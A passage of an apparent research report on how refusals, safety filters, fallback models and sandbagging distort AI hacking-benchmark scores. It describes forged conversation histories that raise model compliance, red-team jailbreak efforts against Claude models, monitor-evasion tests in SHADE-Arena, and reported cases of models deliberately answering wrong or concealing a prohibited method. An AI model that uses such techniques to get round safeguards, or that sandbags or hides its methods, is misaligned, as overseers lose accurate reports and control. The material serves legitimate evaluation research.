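A smaller control with 20 questions showed that an earlier acceptance can raise compliance even when it concerns a different topic. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after the model appeared to have helped with an unrelated password reset, and 77% after it appeared to have accepted the question itself. Forged refusals had little effect on clearly harmless questions, which models still answered in 397 of 400 cases.

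A refusal left in the transcript can cause the model to refuse again, so testers should start each retry in a fresh session. A scaffold that tells the model to continue may produce a different refusal rate from one that starts over.

The second experiment looked more like agent work. A forged dialogue moved in stages from explanation to feasibility to a limited proof of concept, and ended with a request for another version. Average compliance fell from 74.2% on the direct questions to 57.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from complying with 67 of 75 requests to 20, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 72 to 37. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 44 to 59, and its provider blocks fell from 19 to zero.

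Splitting a task into steps can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. A benchmark that does this, for example by scoring the analysis and the exploit in one session, may therefore lower the scores of one developer's models and raise those of another's. The tests used fabricated conversation histories and gave the models no tools, so the size of the effect in real agent runs is unknown.

### Agent runs are not single questions

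Refusal rates on single questions predict refusals in agent runs poorly, and can be too low or too high. A model that refuses each step independently with 1% probability would refuse at least once in about 40% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But most steps in a run are routine, such as listing files or reading an error message, and the task is usually labelled as an exercise, which makes refusals rarer.

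Before mid-2026, the second effect seems to have been stronger. Among the models that Kassianik and colleagues ran on Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 5 of 117 runs and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash in none. The later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 refused or were blocked in nearly all of theirs. Refusal rates differed just as sharply between attack and defence. In the defensive log-investigation exercise, refusals affected only 5 of Fable 5's 93 runs, and it still earned 88% of the points.

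*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) comes closest to reporting refusals by type of attack within agent runs. Its agents attacked 13 Android apps in two ways. They wrote a malicious app that sat on the victim's phone next to the target, or attacked from outside using an ordinary account on the app's server. OpenAI and Anthropic had cleared the accounts used in the study for security work.

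| Agent's model | Blocked while writing a malicious app | Blocked while attacking remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 52 runs | 3 of 44 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 of 52 runs | 20 of 47 runs |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 | none | none |

Opus 4.8's results fit the expectation that malware-like requests are blocked most often, but Opus 5 was blocked about equally often in both settings. These were provider blocks, not refusals written by the model, so the pattern may have more to do with a change in Anthropic's filters than with the models' training. GPT-5.6 Sol had no blocks in 91 runs, in contrast to its Cybench results before the account was verified, which also shows how much depends on the account.

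A high refusal rate did not always lower an agent's score. In the remote setting, where agents had only the packaged app to study, all five broke into the same 2 of 12 apps, even though Opus 5 was blocked in 10 of its 23 runs. It probably would have failed most of those 10 anyway. In 11 of the 66 blocked runs, the exploit still worked because the agent had saved it before the block or continued afterwards.

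General software engineering scores, by contrast, fall very little because of safety interventions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and logged each time a developer's safety system intervened. All 98 interventions fell on 16 of the tasks, and nearly half fell on four, which involved extracting a secret, bypassing a web filter, breaking a cipher and designing a protein. Seven models triggered none. Under normal permissions, the interventions lowered no model's score by more than 2.2 percentage points.

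That figure leaves out the effect of switching to a weaker model. In 27.6% of Fable 5's runs, the safety system flagged at least one request, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Even so, coding scores fall only slightly, while exploitation scores for the same models can fall to zero. A lag calculated by subtracting one score from the other therefore largely measures safeguards.

### Which scores to distrust

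Exploit-writing scores are the most suspect if the tester used a closed model from mid-2026 or later on an ordinary account. Older models also refused a few exploit-writing requests in *PentestEval*, but not enough to hide a large gap between their scores and their ability. A low exploit-writing score from an older model, or from an open-weight model whose transcript shows no refusals, needs another explanation.

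Scores for finding and explaining bugs are more reliable but can still be distorted by refusals. In *CyberDualEval*, five closed models refused at least 28% of the requests its experts considered harmless. Web exploitation scores depend on the prompt. A model may refuse every target in one test and none in another, so a web score means little without the target's address and the instructions the model saw.

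Measurements of reconnaissance skill seem fairly trustworthy. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the web study's planning-only setting, where only GPT-5.2 refused more than 4% of the time. Measurements of defensive log analysis seem similarly trustworthy.

The evidence on reverse engineering is thin and partly contradictory. The competition study grouped prompts containing "reverse engineer", "disassemble" or "decompile" with malware, so its 34.3% figure covers both. In one evaluation, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused mainly reverse-engineering tasks, but Kassianik and colleagues recorded no refusals in its 114 Cybench runs.

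These studies report no separate refusal rate for binary exploitation, the subskill where the lag is supposed to be largest. The web study excluded binary exploitation by design. *CyberDualEval* pools memory errors with web flaws in its main results, and the Cybench refusal counts combine exploitation with cryptography, web attacks, reverse engineering and forensics. It is reasonable to guess that models refuse binary exploits at least as often as web exploits, but these studies can't confirm it. They don't cover evasion or movement through a network any better.

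Some of the missing figures might be available without new experiments. Yang and colleagues labelled their forum questions by task family, including exploits, reconnaissance, credentials, malware and forensics, but reported results by level of risk. With only 150 questions, rates per family calculated from those labels would be rough, but they would come from the same eight models under the same conditions.

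## Filters outside the model and restricted-access versions

Some of the interruptions in these studies came from outside the model. A filter that Anthropic runs as separate software alongside Claude Fable 5 ended all 117 of the model's Cybench runs. A developer can switch off such a filter for chosen customers, which lets testers compare the same model with and without it. This comparison is rarely possible with trained refusals.

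### From request to answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the two models in June, describes a two-stage filter. First, a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second language model, which Anthropic trained for this job, examines it. The two verdicts together determine whether the filter blocks the conversation.

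Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, on variants that imitate jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible. Many hacking benchmarks also consist of long agent tasks, so they closely resemble what the classifiers were trained to detect.

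What happens after the filter fires depends on the product:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June, and a notice tells the user so.
- In the programming interface, which automated benchmarks normally use, the default is a block. The response gives a reason and a category. Developers can opt in to a fallback model, and the response then records the switch.
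- In some other Claude interfaces the fallback is automatic and users cannot turn it off.

So the same model can get two quite different scores on the same tasks. A block lowers the score just as a refusal does. With a fallback, the weaker model's successes count as well, so the observed score is:

S = (1 − f) × p + f × w

Here f is the share of runs that the filter catches at the start, p is the success rate of the unfiltered model, and w is the success rate of the fallback model. If the filter blocks those runs instead of passing them to the fallback model, the last term is zero.

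Anthropic reports that the unfiltered model succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on its Firefox exploitation test, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. It also reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs on another benchmark, ExploitBench. If the filter flagged the same share of Firefox attempts, a tester would measure a success rate of roughly 0.6% when flagged attempts are blocked and 9.4% when Opus 4.8 handles them instead.

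The bounds for refused runs need a correction when there is a fallback, because a run that Opus 4.8 finished may count as a success but isn't evidence of Fable's skill. If b is the share of all runs that the fallback model solved, Fable's true ability lies between S − b and S − b + f. In the Firefox example, that range is 0.6% to 99.9%.

The formula also assumes that the filter fires at the start. On ExploitBench, it fired after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. With fallback switched on, a second model then takes over the run, so a success cannot be credited to either model alone.

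### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has the filter, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to approved users. Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

Anthropic publishes no cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently across every cyber evaluation, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 draws the same conclusion about Fable 5.1. The Opus 4.8 column below therefore stands in for both Fable models.

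| Test | Opus 4.8 (stand-in for Fable 5 and 5.1) | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces the described bug | 78.1% | 83.8% | dropped as saturated |
| OSS-Fuzz: at least crashes the program | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is an internal Anthropic test that covers 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without hints about where to look, then build an exploit primitive from it. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. This test leaves out the browser's outer defences.

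The gap between the public product and the unfiltered model grows with each step from bug to exploit. Between Fable 5 (public) and Mythos 5 (unfiltered), it is 6 points for reproducing a known bug, 18 for finding a new one, and 80 for a working Firefox exploit. Anyone who tested only Fable 5 would see a model that handles bugs well but exploits poorly, the classic sign of a lag in binary exploitation, whereas Mythos 5 shows no such drop.

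The stand-in column is approximate and could be too low or too high. Fable handles the opening turns of a run before the filter fires, which may help the fallback model a little. But Anthropic switched off Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards for ExploitBench, and ordinary users would still face them. The Mythos columns may also be slightly low, because switching off the filter doesn't remove refusals learned in training. Refusals can't have lowered the 98% score on the Firefox test by much, though.

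The choice of fallback model also affects scores. Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8, although the newer Opus 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 52.4% of attempts with safeguards off. If Anthropic changed the fallback to Opus 5, Fable's public exploit scores could rise several-fold without any change to Fable itself.

Version 5.2, released in November, keeps the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity can now apply for Mythos through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity, as the only difference between Fable and Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found the unfiltered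 model, Mythos, has improved at finding vulnerabilities.

### What the filter does to coding scores

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to Anthropic's comparison of the two products on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas outside cybersecurity, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, each with a standard error of about two points. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber filter intervened.

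The 5-point loss on Terminal-Bench is larger than the maximum of 2.2 points that Davidovich and colleagues found on an older version of the benchmark, but it is small next to the loss on exploits. Together, the two losses can turn a lead on exploits into a lag. Fable 5.1 scores 47 points lower on the Firefox test than on Terminal-Bench (8.8 against 55.8), while Mythos 5.1 scores 37 points higher (98.0 against 60.9). Neither gap means much alone, since one test may be easier than the other. But the two models have the same weights and took the same tests, so the 84-point difference between the gaps comes from the filter and the switch to an older model.

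Other benchmarks can also trigger a filter, because Fable 5 has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work on frontier AI development. Some published rankings disclose the use of a fallback model. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8".

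### The skills that the filter targets

Anthropic tries to block work that helps attackers more than defenders. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic and paddo describe roughly this division:

| Open to everyone | Blocked, or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Finding vulnerabilities in compiled binaries |
| Secure coding and patching known flaws | Writing exploits |
| Incident response and containment | Penetration testing |
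| Defensive configuration | Malware such as ransomware |

The first row separates two versions of nearly the same skill. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while people who hunt for bugs in a compiled binary are more often attackers. A tester with an ordinary account could therefore see Fable 5.1 do well at reading source code and much worse at reverse engineering, and mistake the difference for a gap in skill.

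Filters probably lower scores most on binary exploitation tasks, because these often start from a compiled program and always end in an exploit. They lower scores on web exploitation more when the task is a penetration test than when it is a review of a site's source code.

What the filters block also changes between versions. Fable 5's filter blocked vulnerability discovery in source code, but Fable 5.1's allows it. A public bug-finding score could therefore rise even though the unfiltered models did about equally well on OSS-Fuzz (80.0% and 78.7%).

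The filters around a model can change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 was temporarily withdrawn from sale because of US export controls and returned in July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. Users complained that the model had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmark group took a day to show that the weights were the same and that the classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Scores for Fable 5 should therefore be reported with the test date.

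Filters also block work they are not meant to block. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. If it keeps that policy, false alarms will lower the scores of stronger models by more.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI also gives different users different versions, but it places its safeguards differently. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers: refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later detection of abuse. OpenAI mainly strengthened the classifiers for GPT-5.6, and put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra.

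The tiers run from strict to permissive:

- An ordinary account gets the default safeguards.
- A higher-risk account gets a stricter model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can shift for users flagged as potentially high risk, to cover a broader range of dual-use work.
- Verified defenders in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme meet fewer restrictions, as with the React exploit that GPT-5.5 wrote for them.
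- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to Astra's advanced security skills. A small group of testers had that access first.
- Separately trained models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber go to vetted customers and refuse very little authorised work.

With Anthropic's pair, the filter was most of the obstacle, so access to Mythos removes most of the obstacle. With OpenAI's models, the resistance is largely in the weights, so removing the system-level filters barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol complied. "Safeguards disabled" can therefore describe a nearly unobstructed model from one company and a heavily obstructed one from another.

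OpenAI's headline results for Astra come from one of the permissive tiers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, and OpenAI notes that its published results do not reflect the default production version. An outside researcher who runs the benchmark from an ordinary account probably won't reproduce them.

Account-based rules, unlike a fixed filter, can also treat the same user differently over time. Astra's safeguards consider earlier conversations, and OpenAI has widened what its monitoring can see for high-risk users. A researcher who sends hundreds of exploit tasks may start to look like a risky user. If OpenAI reclassifies the account during the evaluation, later tasks will run under stricter safeguards than earlier ones. Repeated attempts would also no longer be independent, although the calculations for retries and "pass@16" assume they are. *Path to Astra* gives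 no criteria for the higher-risk label, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Running the tasks in random order would at least keep the change from being concentrated in one subskill.

Another monitor checks whether Astra itself takes unauthorised actions. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In the programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can affect long-running agents and work that seems unrelated to security. In an automated test, these stops can look like crashes or failures, so testers have to check for them separately.

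### When scores fall as ability rises

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for disallowed help and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through was about a fifth as large for Astra.

If the same rates applied to a benchmark, Astra would need to be able to solve almost five times as many tasks as Sol (41 ÷ 8.5) to match its score. If Sol could solve 40% of the tasks and Astra 90%, Sol would score about 16% and Astra about 8%, so the measured score would halve while the ability more than doubled. If Sol could solve more than about 21% of the tasks, Astra would score lower even if it could solve all of them.

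The rates from the jailbreak tests don't carry over directly to benchmarks, because jailbreak prompts deliberately try to get round the safeguards, while benchmark prompts usually state that the task is an exercise. On an ordinary account, Sol refused or was blocked in 91% of its Cybench runs, compared with 59% on the jailbreak tests. The example illustrates the direction of the effect but can't be used to correct any real score.

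Anthropic measured such a fall directly, using short offensive tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. An automated attacker tried to get each model to do the tasks with its default safeguards on. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, the most capable of the three.

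The same reversal appears in the Cybench study by Kassianik and colleagues, where Fable 5 and the unverified GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below the older GPT-5.5. In a plot of public scores by release date, AI hacking skill would appear to collapse in mid-2026. With fallback on, the line would stay flat at Opus 4.8's level through two Fable releases, even though the unfiltered model's success on the Firefox test rose from 88.4% to 98.0%.

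Public benchmark scores also somewhat understate what a skilled, determined attacker could get, though the filter seems strong. Anthropic reports that AISI's testers needed a few hours with Fable 5's safeguards to get answers to single offensive questions, and about two more days to get some multi-step agent work. They could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. For Fable 5.1, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone.

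Outside researchers can reduce this distortion by recording which model answered each request. Anthropic did this when it tested, with production safeguards on, how well Fable 5.1 resists malicious instructions hidden in an agent's working material. In one coding test, paddo reports, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. In another, all the successful attacks came through the fallback model, and none succeeded against the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. Combining the results into one figure would have counted Opus 4.8's failures as Fable 5.1's. Hacking benchmarks could use the same method to avoid counting Opus 4.8's exploits as Fable 5.1's.

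## Weak results that show no refusal

A log of blocks and fallback answers records only the cases where a safeguard visibly intervened. A model can also attempt every task without objecting and still score below its ability. It may stop early, wrongly decide that a bug can't be exploited, or put in little effort. Its developer may also have trained it to be worse at hacking than at other work.

### Runs that end quietly

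Weak results without refusals are harder to correct for than refusals, because the model might have abandoned any of the failed runs. If a model solves 25% of a set of exploit tasks and never refuses, it could be capable of solving anywhere from 25% to 100% of them.

Transcripts help a little to explain weak results. If a run ends after 20 steps with the conclusion that the bug is harmless, this may be correct, since benchmarks such as ExploitGym include bugs that nobody can exploit. A tester can call that conclusion a mistake only if a person or a stronger model has exploited the same bug.

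Low effort can also come from the tester's settings. For the cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched off extended thinking and left the effort setting at its default, though it gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. Prompts matter too. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, takes instructions more literally than earlier models, and advised users to adjust their prompts and scaffolds. If a benchmark prompt asks for "an analysis of the bug and, if possible, an exploit", a model that takes it literally might stop at the analysis.

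Anthropic directly measured how much stopping early lowers scores on ExploitBench, which has a maximum of 16 capabilities. It ran the benchmark with a plain scaffold and with one called AutoNudge. If a model tries to stop too soon, AutoNudge prompts it to use its full budget of 300 turns. When the model is close to the limit, AutoNudge prompts it to finish its work. Each figure is an average over three trials.

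| Model | Plain scaffold | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.02 | 5.45 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.55 | 9.90 |

Opus 4.7 ended some of its ExploitGym runs early, but nudging it to continue raised its score by only 0.2 capabilities. Mythos Preview gained slightly more, so the gap between them stayed at about six capabilities. Stopping early therefore explains very little of Opus 4.7's low score. Nudges can't help a model that uses all 300 turns on the wrong idea, though.

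Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done something like that on the Firefox exploitation test. The test offers crashes in 50 categories, but almost every successful Mythos Preview run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still came out ahead, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 also recognised the two best bugs but couldn't turn them into exploit primitives, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone. If so, its original score depended on how it divided its time as well as on its skill.

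### Claude Opus 4.7

Training that holds back one skill is even harder to detect from outside. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce cyber capabilities more than other skills. The same announcement advertised notable gains in advanced software engineering. If the effort worked, Anthropic deliberately created a subskill lag.

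The results in the table come from the Opus 4.7 system card, as reported by Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The coding scores come from The Decoder and are for SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real code repositories. "Partial control" on Firefox means that the model could partly steer the crashing program but could not run its own code.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
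|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% | 86.8% (partial or full, from a later run) |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

The changes from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 are mixed evidence of a deliberate reduction in hacking skills. The coding score rose by 11 points while Cybench was unchanged and CyberGym fell by one point, a pattern that a deliberate reduction might produce. But Opus 4.7 gained partial control of Firefox about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and exploit development is presumably the skill a developer would most want to limit. The rise in full exploits from 0.8% to 1.2% means little, since it is a change from two to three successes in 250 trials.

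The one-point fall on CyberGym is also too small to mean much, since with 1,507 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points. The choice of baseline matters far more. In the Mythos Preview system card, published shortly before, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, not 74%. Measured against 67%, Opus 4.7 improved by six points.

Other scores also shifted between reports:

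- *Section 3*, a walkthrough of the charts in the Mythos Preview card, lists Opus 4.6 at 100% on Cybench, compared with 96% in the Opus 4.7 card. Anthropic had found grading errors that marked some correct answers as wrong, so figures from different cards may not match.
- The Opus 4.8 card puts Opus 4.7 at 35.2% for at least partial control of Firefox, ten points below the figure for partial control in Opus 4.7's own card. Even the lower number is well above Opus 4.6.

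The direction of the Firefox result seems solid, unlike that of the CyberGym result. Filters can't explain either result, because Anthropic measured both with safeguards off. Anthropic reports that with safeguards on, Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1% of the CyberGym bugs and scored zero on Firefox.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview does not measure the reduction. Opus 4.6 trailed Mythos Preview by just as much on full Firefox exploits, and thezvi attributes part of Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. Measuring the reduction would require the score of an Opus 4.7 trained without it, which Anthropic has not published.

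Later models make Opus 4.7's flat scores on Cybench and CyberGym a little more suspicious, though Cybench was already nearly saturated and had almost no room to show progress. Opus 4.8, released in May, produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials and at least partial control in 68.8%. If Anthropic dropped the reduction for Opus 4.8, some of that jump could be the held-back skill returning. If Anthropic kept it, general improvement more than offset it. For Opus 5, in July, Anthropic said it had done no specific cyber training and that any such skill probably came from general gains. Opus 5 still wrote full exploits in about half of its trials, so ordinary progress in other areas can raise exploit skill a great deal, which makes a lasting reduction difficult.

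### Lost ability or learned reluctance

Anthropic did not describe how it tried to reduce the skills, and different methods could produce the same scores. A developer could leave exploit tasks out of the training, so that the model never develops the ability. It could also train the model to give weaker answers on security tasks. Much of the skill may then remain in the weights, and someone who can retrain the model might recover it with little effort.

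Google's Gemma also has a gap in its hacking scores even though it doesn't refuse the tasks, and because its weights are open, anyone can run the retraining experiment on it. For Opus 4.7, outsiders have only the scores and, if they ran the tests themselves, the transcripts.

The most informative experiment is to fine-tune the model on a few solved tasks and watch how fast its score rises. A few worked exploits can't teach binary exploitation from nothing, so if they bring a large, sudden improvement on unrelated bugs, the model probably had the skill already. If the score rises gradually as examples are added, the model is probably learning.

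Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Opus 4.8, for a different skill. In the SHADE-Arena test environment, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 on successful runs by an earlier snapshot of the model in another environment. With extended thinking on, the share of side tasks it completed rose from 20% to 52%, but the share it completed without the monitor noticing rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%, a difference that could be chance. The training made the model far more willing to do the side task but hardly any better at hiding it. Anthropic could not have separated willingness from the ability to hide if it had measured only undetected successes.

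Testers can also compare the released model with a helpful-only version of it. If the helpful-only version scores much higher on the same exploit tasks, learned caution was lowering the released model's score. The comparison can miss a skill that the developer reduced early in training, because both versions may then be built from the same weakened model and score equally low. A tester would take the low scores for a lack of ability, even if fine-tuning could restore the skill.

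Time spent per task is the easiest evidence to collect, even for an outside tester. If a model works for 200 turns on a difficult coding problem but quits exploit tasks after 30, it is probably treating them differently. A model with weak hacking skills also gives up when it makes no progress, so the comparison needs tasks that the model has a fair chance of solving. Repeating the runs with nudges to continue then shows whether more turns would have helped.

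### Hiding a skill on purpose

A model might also sandbag because it recognises that it is being tested and expects a high score to have consequences, such as tighter safeguards. This is a bigger problem for testers than learned reluctance, because the model may try to make its failures look natural.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether testers could uncover such a hidden skill. They trained language models to answer at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could measure the true ability by using the password, so they knew how much an elicitation method had to recover without it.

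Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole skill. It also tended to unlock other skills the researchers had hidden, even those behind different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, still often worked.

The method becomes unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available, such as when the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people writing them. This matters for binary exploitation because experts take a long time to write working exploits for hard targets, and a model fine-tuned on mediocre exploits may learn to produce mediocre ones. The locked models also didn't resist the extra training, but researchers have since found that training can make models resist elicitation by reinforcement learning. A large recovery is therefore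 good evidence of hidden skill, but a failed recovery is weaker evidence that there is none.

### What developers' checks have found

Developers now look for deliberate underperformance before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research described a staged test in which the model o3 read that models would not be released if they scored too well on a chemistry test. It reasoned that it should get some questions wrong on purpose. The setup was artificial, but it showed that a model could think of underperforming without being told to.

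In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported a milder case from internal testing. An early version accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question using a method its instructions prohibited. It did not report this, and worked on the question again while reasoning that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic estimated that concealment of this general kind occurred in under 0.001% of interactions, and found no clear cases in the final model. According to thezvi, the check of Opus 4.7 found one similar instance and otherwise suggested that sandbagging was very rare. In both cases the model seems to have been hiding how it got an answer rather than hiding an ability.

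The Opus 4.8 check has the clearest numbers. Anthropic sampled 780 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, 240 on AI research and 540 on biology. Mythos Preview graded each from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and gave a second score for anything concerning. Researchers then read the five transcripts that passed a low threshold on either score. Four came from the same biology task and showed Opus 4.8 weighing conflicting demands. In the fifth, it wrote a file of repeated junk, blamed "an editor glitch" and corrected itself. Anthropic found no clear sign of sandbagging.

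If the grader had caught every case, zero in 780 would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the grader could only judge what was in the transcript, and a model that tries a little less hard may leave no sign of it there. The same card also reports that Opus 4.8 often failed when told to keep certain words or ideas out of its reasoning, so it would probably have had trouble concealing a plan to fail.

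None of the 780 transcripts came from a cyber test, so the check provides no direct evidence about whether Opus 4.8 held back on exploits. The 500 transcripts from one group of biology tests came from a helpful-only version, which Anthropic used because refusals lower the released model's scores on some of those tests. In the card's cyber chapter, Anthropic reports results with safeguards on and off but does not mention a helpful-only version.

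## Helpful-only and unfiltered models in pre-deployment cyber tests

Switching off a model's filter doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training, so its score can still fall short of its ability. Developers make helpful-only models to avoid this problem. They use these models to estimate what a person could do after getting past every safeguard, for example by stealing the weights or finding a reliable jailbreak.

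### Making a helpful-only model

A developer can make a helpful-only model by dropping or reversing the training comparisons in which raters preferred a refusal, so that training always favors the most useful answer. It can also take a model that already refuses and train it further on requests it used to decline, paired with full answers. OpenAI trained refusals out of its open-weight model gpt-oss to see what an attacker could turn it into.

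Some developers reduce refusals in only one area. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, both models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers. The models may still have failed some runs because they refused.

Neither method produces an exact copy of the released model without its refusals. If a developer branches off the helpful-only version early and keeps improving the main model for another month, the helpful-only version misses those improvements. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, developers often test at three stages:

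- before they apply any safety measures, to find the model's maximum ability
- after they add safeguards, to see how much the safeguards reduce it
- as close to release as possible, to catch anything the model gained in late training

The developer therefore tests the model's maximum ability before the late gains, and by the last test the safeguards are in place. To measure the finished model's full ability, the developer has to make a helpful-only version of it while trying to release the model.

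Retraining a finished model avoids the problem of an old checkpoint but can change the model's skills. Training on good worked answers to hacking requests teaches the model some hacking, and training on sloppy ones may make it worse at it. So the gap between a helpful-only score and a filters-off score combines the effect of refusals with any change in skill.

In a hypothetical example, a released model with its filters off solves 40% of exploit tasks and 70% of ordinary coding tasks, while its helpful-only version solves 52% and 66%. The helpful-only version scores 12 points higher on exploits but 4 points lower on coding, where neither version refuses anything. Refusals lowered the released model's exploit score by 12 points if the helpful-only version got worse only at coding, or by 16 if it also lost 4 points of exploit skill. Running both versions on some tasks that neither refuses shows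 whether they still have similar skills, though it can't determine which estimate is right.

### Who tested which version

The UK and US AI safety institutes, now called AISI and CAISI, began joint testing in late 2024 with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The business magazine Raconteur reports that the testers saw similar cyber risks in the two models, although o1 had unusual problems with reliability and tools. An agent that can't use its tools properly loses points on hacking tasks regardless of what it knows, so weak elicitation may have lowered o1's scores.

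Accounts of the 2026 tests are more explicit about safeguards, mostly because several tests went wrong and the organisations had to explain them. The clearest is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Claude models in those tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public product, but they kept their safety training, so they were not the helpful-only versions that Anthropic sometimes uses. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and an OpenAI post (2026) on outside testing describe similar arrangements. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the Zero Energy range, gives a shorter description.

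| Tester | Test | Models | Filters | Refusals learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model | Off | Reduced |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests in the Opus 4.8 system card, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Tested both on and off | No helpful-only version mentioned |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Capture-the-flag, 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Off | Kept |
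| Irregular, for OpenAI | Capture-the-flag, 2026 | Not named | "Reduced-safeguard configurations" | Not stated |
| AISI | Two cyber ranges, July 2026 | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | Not stated, but at least partly active in Mythos 5 |
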